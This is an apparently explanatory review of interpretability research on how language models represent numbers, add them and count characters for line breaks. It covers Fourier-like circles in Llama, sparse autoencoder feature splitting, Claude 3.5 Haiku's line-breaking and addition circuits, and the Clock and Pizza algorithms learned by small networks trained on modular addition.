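Some of these neurons also show how the model might combine two numbers. Each neuron in Llama reads its input through two vectors and roughly multiplies the results. In the hours task, one neuron uses the first vector to detect hours that are multiples of 5 and the second to detect offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is large only when both are present, in which case the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By the team's criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers between their vectors this way in the hours task. None do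 in plain addition, where both vectors respond to both numbers.

Feucht and colleagues describe two parity neurons in the period-2 group, one active when an even and an odd number are added and the other only when both numbers are even. Removing just these two neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the fast waves from all the MLPs left accuracy at 98 per cent, because attention did most of that computation.

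### Working out 18 + 4

On the six circles, 18 + 4 = 22 becomes six sums of angles, one on each circle. On the period-5 circle, 18 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. They add up to 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn, the angle for a remainder of 2. On the period-20 circle, 324° and 72° add up to 36° after a full turn, which also represents a remainder of 2. The other circles give remainders of 0 for period 2, 2 for period 10, and 22 for periods 50 and 100.

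Each number from 0 to 99 has its own angle on the period-100 circle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error in reading the angle would give the wrong answer. The other circles can together identify 22 without the period-100 circle. Of the 100 numbers, 50 are even, and ten of those leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 (2, 12, 22 and so on up to 92). Period 20 reduces the list to 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and period 50 leaves only 22.

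A network doesn't eliminate candidates one at a time, but it can get the same result by adding scores. Suppose each circle gives a candidate m a score of cos(2π(m − 22)/T), which is 1 when the angles match and −1 when they are opposite. With all six circles weighted equally, which is a simplification, the totals are:

| Candidate | All six circles | Without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
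| 21 or 23 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 32 | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| 42 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 72 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 122 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

Removing period 2 makes 21 and 23 the closest competing answers below 100, and the gap is much smaller. This matches the result of removing the parity neurons.

The tie between 22 and 122 explains the 114. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so adding 100 to a number leaves it at the same point on every circle. A state that holds only these angles is therefore the same for 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for months or hours, because the sums are small, so when a plain addition prompt receives this state, the model has to get the hundreds digit from somewhere else.

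The real neurons only partly matched the table. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed strongly in the right directions, while those for 50 and 100 were close to zero. The four active groups would give equal support to 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, so something outside the 28 neurons must supply the answer's approximate size. The team suspects its cut-off missed some neurons with long periods. When it kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most errors in plain addition occurred when both numbers were large.

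### One neuron under two descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues could describe the even-sum neuron differently from Feucht and colleagues. Suppose the neuron is active only when both operands are even and shows no other pattern. Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure would then give it a score of about 0.67 for "the sum is even", enough for the label. This is a heuristic under the formal definition in the first section, since always choosing an even number is often wrong. In Feucht and colleagues' account, the same neuron supplies part of the sum's position on the period-2 circle and, with the other circles, helps give the exact answer.

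The two descriptions are compatible, and Nikankin and colleagues themselves said that Fourier features were only part of a more complex mechanism. They describe an unordered combination of cues, but adding up the scores from six circles is unordered too. The descriptions differ more in whether the cues form a complete set. Remainders for 20 and 50 determine every number below 100, whereas a mix of ranges and digit patterns might not determine them all.

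The studies also examined different things:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Tasks | Four basic operations | Addition, and counting forward in months, weekdays and hours |
| Operands in plain arithmetic | 0 to 300 | 1 to 100 |
| Layers searched for neurons | 16 onwards | 18 |
| Neurons selected | 200 per layer for each operation, by effect on the answer | 28, by how far they write to the subspace for the sum |

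The difference in layers may account for much of the disagreement. Most of the layers in the first study come after layer 18, as do the neurons for the range 150 to 180 (layer 24) and for numbers near 63 or 64 (layer 31). If layer 18 forms the sum as a set of angles, many later neurons may be converting it into scores for particular numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J, where MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The later neurons raise and lower the logits of numbers periodically, but in patterns too complicated for simple trigonometric formulas to describe. These neurons would look like a bag of heuristics if studied one at a time.

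*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) provides some support for this timing. Probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct could identify the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 onward, but the correct answer became the model's top prediction only between layers 23 and 31. The result for separate digits fits less well. Probes for the individual digits of three-digit sums became reliable only after about layer 28, although a period-10 circle in layer 18 should already give the last digit. Probes alone also cannot show when the model uses the information.

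There is also evidence that different tasks share a small core of neurons. When Naganna and colleagues compared the top-ranked neurons for symbols, code and word problems, the overlap was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they added lower-ranked ones. A few neurons shared by every format, alongside more specialised ones, would fit the angle account well, but the study did not test whether the shared neurons work with angles.

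Other findings are harder to reconcile. A neuron with a period of 100 that is active for answers between 150 and 180 should also be active between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If the layer-24 neuron is active in only one interval between 0 and 300, it doesn't belong to any of the six groups. It might have a longer period or detect a single range, but we can't tell which from sums up to 200. Neurons labelled with remainders after division by 3 or 7 would not fit either, although Arora and colleagues found no clear examples for addition. Nobody has run the tests from *Arithmetic in the Wild* on multiplication or division. In GPT-J, the helix did worse on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5 than a general-purpose summary of the vectors with the same number of dimensions.

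For small sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the angle account currently has better evidence. It is much shorter than a list of thousands of labels, and it explains results that no one would have predicted from the labels, such as 114 appearing in place of 14. A cue like "the sum is between 10 and 20" would have prevented that confusion, but the result shows only that such cues are missing from the patched subspace. The 28 neurons were selected because they write to that subspace, so the study would have missed a range detector that writes elsewhere. The model was 86 per cent accurate with only those neurons in layer 18, which limits how much the selection could have missed in that layer, but not in later ones.

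A model that represents numbers as angles may still lack a general procedure for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic, probes could find the last digits of both operands but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. The paper concludes that training on a limited range can produce an orderly arrangement of numbers without a rule that works outside that range. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition with single-token answers, whether Fourier features appear depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Several strategies solve that task, so finding one in Llama is weak evidence of what another model will use.

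### Errors as a test

A model that adds with angles should be off by 10 more often than by 1. With the periods from Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix (2, 5, 10 and 100) and equal weights, the right answer scores 4 in the scheme above, answers off by 10 score 3.81, and answers off by 1 score 1.12. In GPT-J, 46 per cent of the wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high.

Failing to carry a 1, as in written addition, would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. They suspect that the model computes the sum correctly but reads it out badly. But a bag of heuristics could also explain these errors if the last-digit neurons are reliable and the range neurons are imprecise. The errors rule out some versions of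 each account but don't show which account is right.

Changing the angles and observing the errors is a stronger test. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that some number tokens deviate from their model's wave pattern, which explains some of its arithmetic errors. Moving those tokens' vectors closer to the pattern improved accuracy. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, also reduced errors by strengthening the wave pattern, which they found in nearly the same form across model families. If each detector had learned its own cue, this correction would be less likely to help. But the first paper found that the model OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern.

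Models that write long sums digit by digit need a different explanation, because they do have to carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. For each column they defined a carry potential

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. If those sums are 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. The resulting digits were usually off by one.

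This third account overlaps with both of the others. The model gets one part of the answer exactly (here the column sum, and in single-token addition the last digit) and relies on an approximate size for the rest, which is where the errors come from. On this view, whether a model uses a heuristic or an algorithm is partly a question of how precise its estimate of size is.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found similar errors in much larger models. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88, 63 and 92 per cent of the errors respectively. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The noise account predicts errors in these cases, because Φ is then close to 1. The errors also looked independent,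 so the probability of getting a sum with n close carries right is about (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failing at any one of them.

Most of the errors in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignment errors, in which the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. These errors concern how a model lines up its inputs, so they are not evidence for or against any of the three accounts of how models add.

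*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested the noise account on multiplication of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, and it fitted worse than a flat line. Across all the problems, the model got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 93 per cent of the wrong digits had the right parity, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance. So the model can keep track of whether a digit is odd or even, even when it gets the digit wrong. Either a separate circle for parity or a separate parity heuristic would explain this. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such effect, but both got fewer than 30 per cent of the products right, and their errors may be too close to guesses to reveal a method.

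## Line-breaking and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, studied through sparse features

Sparse dictionaries, like single neurons, can contain range detectors such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180", and the way researchers train the dictionaries makes such detectors likely. Two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, show how much this can matter. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a sparse dictionary to study how Haiku adds, and reported a set of heuristics. In October 2025, several of the same researchers studied how Haiku decides where to break a line of text. They again started from features that each covered a range of numbers, but this time they found that the features were pieces of a single curve.

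### Why sparse dictionaries split a quantity

An SAE rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from its dictionary,

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where each direction d has length one and each weight a is zero or positive. The weight is the feature's activation on that input. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the weights, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

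The squared distance measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The rest is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest weights. Neither version rewards keeping one quantity in one place.

Suppose a network stores a number's last digit, or anything else that runs in a cycle, as a point on a circle of radius 1. If only one feature may be active at a time, the SAE reproduces a point well only when a direction in its dictionary passes close to that point. With N evenly spaced directions, the error is largest midway between two neighbouring directions, where it equals sin(180°/N). Keeping the error to 10 per cent therefore takes at least 32 directions. If two features may be active at once, three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° are enough, because a mixture of the two nearest directions reproduces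 any point exactly. The network has the same circle in both cases, but a researcher who reads the features one by one will find 32 narrow detectors in the first dictionary and three broad ones in the second.

Allowing more active features does not remove the incentive to split, because the penalty still applies. With three directions, the point at 60° needs a weight of 1 on each neighbour, a total of 2, while a direction at 60° would need only a single weight of 1. With N directions, exact reconstruction requires a total weight of at most 1/cos(180°/N), which is 2 for three directions, 1.41 for four, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on this circle with 4, 8 and 24 features. The loss kept falling slightly as each feature covered a shorter arc, and dozens of features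 could be added before the improvement stopped.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that splitting is unavoidable when fewer features may be active than the quantity has dimensions. Let d be the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the quantity (2 for a circle), k the number of features that may be active for it, t its distance from the origin and ε the largest error allowed. When k is less than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

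N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active feature the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a six-dimensional quantity with two active features the exponent is 2, so halving the error quadruples it. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough. (The proof lets weights be negative, so the circle above would need 16 directions instead of 32, and two instead of three.) In a test on artificial data, a 16-dimensional quantity took up about 32 directions when 64 could be active in total, and about 647 when only 32 could.

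They also prove that, unless the penalty is too strong, adding another direction within the same space lowers the penalised loss even when the dictionary can already reproduce the quantity exactly. This result doesn't cover SAEs that keep only the k largest weights. The bound on N assumes that the quantity fills some patch of its space in every direction. A circle does this within its plane, but a thin curve winding through six dimensions does not, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

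It is less clear how far real dictionaries split, and Michaud and colleagues left the question open. They worried that an SAE might use most of its features on a few common curves and miss rarer things. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones. But when they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, a setup they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped splitting at about two features per dimension. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi assumes a fixed distance and the best possible weights for every input, and a real SAE's simple encoder may not find those weights. Michaud and colleagues also looked for near-duplicate directions in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B and found few.

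In Llama 3.1 8B, at least, SAEs do break curves up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 and examined quantities such as temperature, colour and the year. They distinguish capture, where a few features together span the whole curve, from shattering, where separate features cover separate stretches. The trained SAEs fell in between, in what the team calls dilution, where many overlapping features share each curve, far more than the number of dimensions it occupies. In most SAEs, some of the features for the year responded to its last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. Viewed separately, these features look much like the digit and range heuristics in the arithmetic studies, although the average activations for the years form a smooth curve.

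### Features with holes in them

Sparse training can also distort a feature that isn't part of a curve. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on learning hierarchies of features, gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Both should be active on the word "Lily", but sparse training favors fewer active features, so it pushes the general feature to respond to every female name except Lily, an effect called feature absorption. A researcher who reads the general feature's label will see a rule with an arbitrary exception, as if the network had learned female names imperfectly. The network may have no such exception, because the "Lily" feature can also encode that Lily is a female name.

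In 2024, Chanin and colleagues studied splitting and absorption using features for the first letter of a word, and Anders and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on toy models learned composed features. A composed feature merges properties that vary independently. For example, an SAE might learn one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". So a sparse dictionary can make a network look more like a collection of special cases even when nothing continuous is involved.

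### Grouping the pieces

One remedy is to apply the sparsity to groups of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE computes several weights for each group and keeps the groups with the largest overall activation. It does not penalize using several directions within a group, so a circle fits into one group. On GPT-2, with groups of six directions, the main features for a word's first letter failed completely in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best ordinary SAE. On Mistral-7B, a search found 77 ordinary features but only 8 groups that respond to the names of months, and one of those groups held all twelve months in a ring.

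The grouped version was slightly less accurate. On a scale where 100 per cent means the language model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations, it scored 98.7 per cent and ordinary SAEs scored about 99.6. Automatically written descriptions also predicted the groups' activity slightly less well. A group is only a space, so someone still has to work out what the directions inside it mean, often by hand.

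Groups do not always end the splitting either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested a similar method on artificial data containing 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. The best-matching group recovered 77 per cent of a feature's variance on average, against 36 per cent for the best-matching single feature of an ordinary SAE. But even with as many groups as features, some curves still split, nearly always across exactly two groups. A rule that stops overlapping groups from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curves from 77 to 90 per cent.

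The opposite error also occurred when a three-dimensional group sometimes combined up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. A grouped SAE can make this error because it represents features in spaces of a certain size. An ordinary SAE represents every feature as a separate direction, so it tends to split features that span several dimensions.

Researchers can also train an ordinary SAE and regroup its features afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that are active together more or less often than their separate frequencies would predict. This recovered distinct groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, as well as a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text that nobody had been looking for. Comparing the features' directions worked badly, because features that cover different parts of one curve may point in different directions. They call regrouping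 a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the statistics. On the artificial data from Jerpelea and Ananthram, regrouping raised the SAE's score from 36 per cent to as much as 65, but this dropped to 59 or lower when unrelated features tended to occur together.

### How Haiku breaks lines

Many of the texts that language models train on, including source code, old emails and court rulings, have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line will break, though it receives only tokens, without their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line ends in "also called" and has reached 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To predict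 this, it needs the current line's character count, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was placing line breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the team found ten that each respond to a range of character counts since the last newline, with activation rising and falling smoothly across the range. For example, one responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another to counts of roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and for most counts, two features are active.

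The team suspected that these features were parts of a continuous representation. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer 2 residual stream over the tokens at that count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. When the team rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

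The model stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions, even though a linear probe can predict the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while the activations stay similar in size. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and large differences in activation size cause trouble elsewhere in a transformer. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve also allows a comparison that a straight line does not.

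Haiku makes that comparison in attention. An attention head computes how much to draw from an earlier position by transforming the vectors at both positions and taking their dot product, which is large when the transformed vectors point the same way. Haiku stores the current count at the current token and the line width at the preceding newline, each on its own curve. The team found a head whose weights turn one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, and the same weights work for every line width.

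One such head is not precise enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances that matter. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there must be others, because one head's output could not produce enough curvature.

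In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces. Adding the two vectors gives a roughly planar arrangement, in which a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary distinguished the places that need a newline from the others with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place that needs one would outscore a randomly chosen place that doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from the model's guess about the next word.

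### What the interventions can settle

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count in two ways. Removing the six-dimensional space from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions where a newline came next and had little effect elsewhere. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example directly, with

patched activation = original activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average for the true count and μ_c the average for some other count c. Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

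These results show that Haiku uses the information in that space, but not whether to describe it as a curve or as ten range detectors, because both descriptions predict the same changes. The small number of dimensions does not settle the question either, since ten overlapping detectors would also trace out a curve in at most ten dimensions. The team treats the two descriptions as different views of the same object.

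The better argument for the curve is that it simplifies the description of the next step, in which a head detects the end of the line. Described through features, the head follows many separate rules, one of which pairs "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" with "the current count is 35 to 50". Ten features for the count and ten for the width would make a hundred such pairs, each with its own strength. Described through the curves, the head performs a single rotation that works at every width, and this description led to a correct prediction about the other heads. Gurnee and colleagues consider the feature description true but unnecessarily complicated, and they call the extra burden a "complexity tax".

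Judged by description length, this head can look like a long list of rules or a short procedure, depending on the method used to study it. Even the feature account isn't quite a bag of heuristics, because its stages have an order. Token lengths lead to the count and the width, which lead to the characters remaining and then to the decision. But the feature account doesn't show the regularity within each stage.

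Averaging, by contrast, can make the count look cleaner than it is. The 95 per cent figure describes the 150 averages, and individual tokens vary around them. A probe trained after layer 1 was typically off by about 5 characters, although later layers sharpen the estimate. Some of the variation is systematic. The team found three features for counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at any line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of a line. Averaging over all widths combines them, so the curve leaves out some interaction between count and width.

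Haiku's method for obtaining the character count is even rougher. It relies mainly on five attention heads in the first layer. Each head in effect estimates how many tokens have passed since the newline, multiplies by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Combining the five gives an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the next layer raises it to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues call each head's output a heuristic estimate. So Haiku uses a general procedure to compare counts, but it gets those counts by adding several rough estimates.

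The count can also go wrong where exact counting would not. In files that record changes to source code, the characters "@@" mark a point where it can make sense to restart the count. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model became worse at predicting the newline. The team tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones associated with code, disrupted the prediction badly. Haiku's line-breaking is therefore a heuristic by the strict definition in the first section, under which one wrong answer is enough.

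### Why the team needed the features anyway

Sparse dictionaries are still useful for finding the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the geometry without them, partly to test whether features were worth using, and made little progress with probes and patching alone. They had not separated the line's width from the current count, and they trained probes for a mixture of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also did not expect the width to appear only at newline tokens, and their first probes looked for a number along a single direction. They learned from the features which quantities to look for and where.

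The team at first saw dozens of features related to newlines, and reading the texts that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the team plotted each feature's activation on the rewrapped text against the count.

The geometric method also requires a known quantity to plot activations against. Researchers can average activations for each character count because every token has a known count. Most of what a language model represents has no such scale, and the team relied on features alone for the more semantic steps in line-breaking, such as choosing the word "aluminum". The geometric method is therefore biased toward finding smooth curves for quantities that people already know how to order, and it reveals much less about the rest.

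Dictionaries can divide a curve consistently rather than at random. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and found features with very similar ranges each time. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count has to be near zero, anchors the pattern. The similar ranges are evidence that larger dictionaries do not keep splitting the curve more finely in this case, although the three features that depend on line width show that some splitting occurs.

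### Haiku's account of 36 + 59

The March 2025 study of addition came in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to many behaviours of Haiku. The researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE, it is trained to be accurate while keeping few features active. The version for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. For a single prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph showing how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and grouped similar features by hand.

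On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into parallel paths. In the path for approximate size, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Another path has intermediate precision, and together the paths favour 95. The researchers use the term "lookup-table features" for the features that combine the operands, because each works like an entry in a memorised addition table. They describe the parallel paths as heuristics and say their findings broadly agree with the account by Nikankin and colleagues.

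Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a sum of one part from each operand:

f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). For a detector of "the sum is 5", both values on the left must be positive. At least one value on the right must then be positive too, so the detector will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore compute the exact sum directly from two separate numbers. Several features must first detect particular combinations.

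Ameisen and colleagues attribute this limit to both Haiku and the transcoder, since each applies a threshold to a sum. It would not hold in the same way for Llama, whose neurons multiply two readings of their input. Such a neuron can tell these four cases apart in one step, even though each reading on its own obeys the rule:

| Numbers added | One reading | Other reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
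| 1 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A transcoder of this kind trained on Llama might therefore need lookup-table features for a step that Llama's neurons compute differently. A researcher could then conclude that Llama had memorised a table, when the table was only a result of the transcoder's limits.

The researchers checked the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the "ends in 6" feature, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the idea of separate paths. Reversing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the answer over about five numbers. If the remaining paths narrow the sum to about five consecutive candidates, the last digit is enough to pick out the answer. For this prompt at least, the heuristics seem to combine into an exact procedure.

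Haiku also uses the same features well beyond written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year of a volume is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so the year for volume 36 ends in 5. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default but also contribute to the multiplication that leads to 27. These features behave more like a subroutine that the model can use for different purposes than like independent votes for an answer.

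The method behind the graphs gives useful insight for only a minority of prompts, and the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what a head passes on but not why the head attends where it does. This would have hidden the most important step in line-breaking, so the later study had to add a way of tracing attention patterns back to features.

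### Could Haiku's addition be redescribed?

Gurnee and colleagues did not extend their analysis of the character count to addition, but the features for approximate size look like good candidates for it. Each covers a range of values, and, like the character-count features, they probably divide up a quantity that varies smoothly. One could test this by averaging Haiku's activations for each sum, looking for a curve, and then checking whether moving the activations along it changes the answer by the expected amount.

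Haiku might instead compute the last digit by the kind of rotation that other researchers found in Llama, in which the angles for 6 and 9 on a circle of period 10 add up to the angle for 5. A sparse dictionary trained on a network that worked this way might well contain a separate feature for each pair of digits, for the same reason that it covers a circle with many directions. So finding lookup-table features doesn't show that Haiku has memorised a table.

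The published interventions give the rotation little support, though. If 6 were only a point on one circle of period 10, reversing its vector would move it halfway round to 1, and the sum would end in 0. Reversing 9 instead would move it to 4, and the sum would also end in 0. The model's actual answers were 98 and 91. Several circles together might behave differently, and reversing a feature is a crude intervention that can disturb whatever else depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, because a simple pattern that fits 98 would have predicted 92 where the model answered 91.

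Smaller changes would better test whether Haiku adds angles or uses a memorised table. If it adds angles, slightly disturbing the last-digit path should turn 95 into 94 or 96 more often than into 91 or 98, and damaging the entry for 6 and 9 should also affect neighbouring pairs such as 6 and 8. There is no reason to expect either effect from a memorised table.

However, the size features matter more than the last digit for deciding whether the model uses a heuristic or an algorithm. The last-digit table has only 55 entries if order doesn't matter, and a complete table is always right, so it is already a short and exact procedure. Redescribing it as a rotation would shorten the description without making the procedure more reliable. The size features cover ranges of values, so each looks imprecise on its own. Whether they estimate the sum accurately depends on how finely they work together,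 which can't be determined from the label of any single feature.

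## Modular addition in small networks, where the answer was known in advance

The idea that a network might add numbers as angles came from studying networks far smaller than Llama or Haiku, trained only on modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

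Modular addition became the standard example of a clean algorithm for several reasons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one, and each has a single right answer. They also already had the mathematics to analyze it, since the numbers from 0 to 112 form a cycle and a Fourier transform splits any function on a cycle into waves.

Training also favours a general solution. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the pairs. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but failed on the other pairs until about pass 10,000, when it quickly learned to answer nearly all of them. This delayed jump is called grokking, and the networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay shrinks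 all the weights a little at every step, which penalises memorising because it needs larger weights than the general solution.

### The Clock procedure

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360° × kn/113. With frequency 1, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. The angles add up to 401.4°, or 41.4° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 13.

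Because the network has only the cosine and sine of each angle, it has to combine products:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 55 and 71, the first line gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.75, the cosine of 41.4°. The last step scores every candidate answer c as in the 18 + 4 example:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The network the team studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 13 scores 5 and no other candidate scores above 2.6. Other researchers later named this procedure the Clock.

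The evidence for the five frequencies was unusually complete. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss (a measure of error) by 70 per cent. The five-frequency version therefore differs from the real network, since it performs better.

### The Pizza procedure

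The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide because a head multiplies what it copies from each position by a weight that depends on the tokens there. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with constant attention, which can only add the two numbers' vectors before they reach the MLP. They used a modulus of 59, but the procedure they found, which they called the Pizza, works for any modulus p.

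The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle. With w = 2πk/p, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 55 and 71 on the frequency-1 circle, it lies at 200.7°, halfway between the two angles. Doubling this gives 401.4° again. Neurons can do the doubling without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a few neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The score for each candidate is then approximately

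score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, and it depends on how far apart the inputs are. If they differ by 56 modulo 113, they sit almost opposite each other and the midpoint almost coincides with the centre:

|cos(π × 56/113)| = 0.014

All 113 candidates then score between −0.014 and 0.014, and the right answer scores only about 0.00002 higher than its neighbours. For example, 10 + 66 and 40 + 96 have different answers (76 and 23), but both midpoints lie within 0.014 of the centre. In exact arithmetic the right answer would still score highest, but a real network is too noisy to distinguish such small differences reliably.

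A second circle can fix this, because its blind spots are elsewhere. The first factor has these values for two frequencies:

| Difference between the inputs | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
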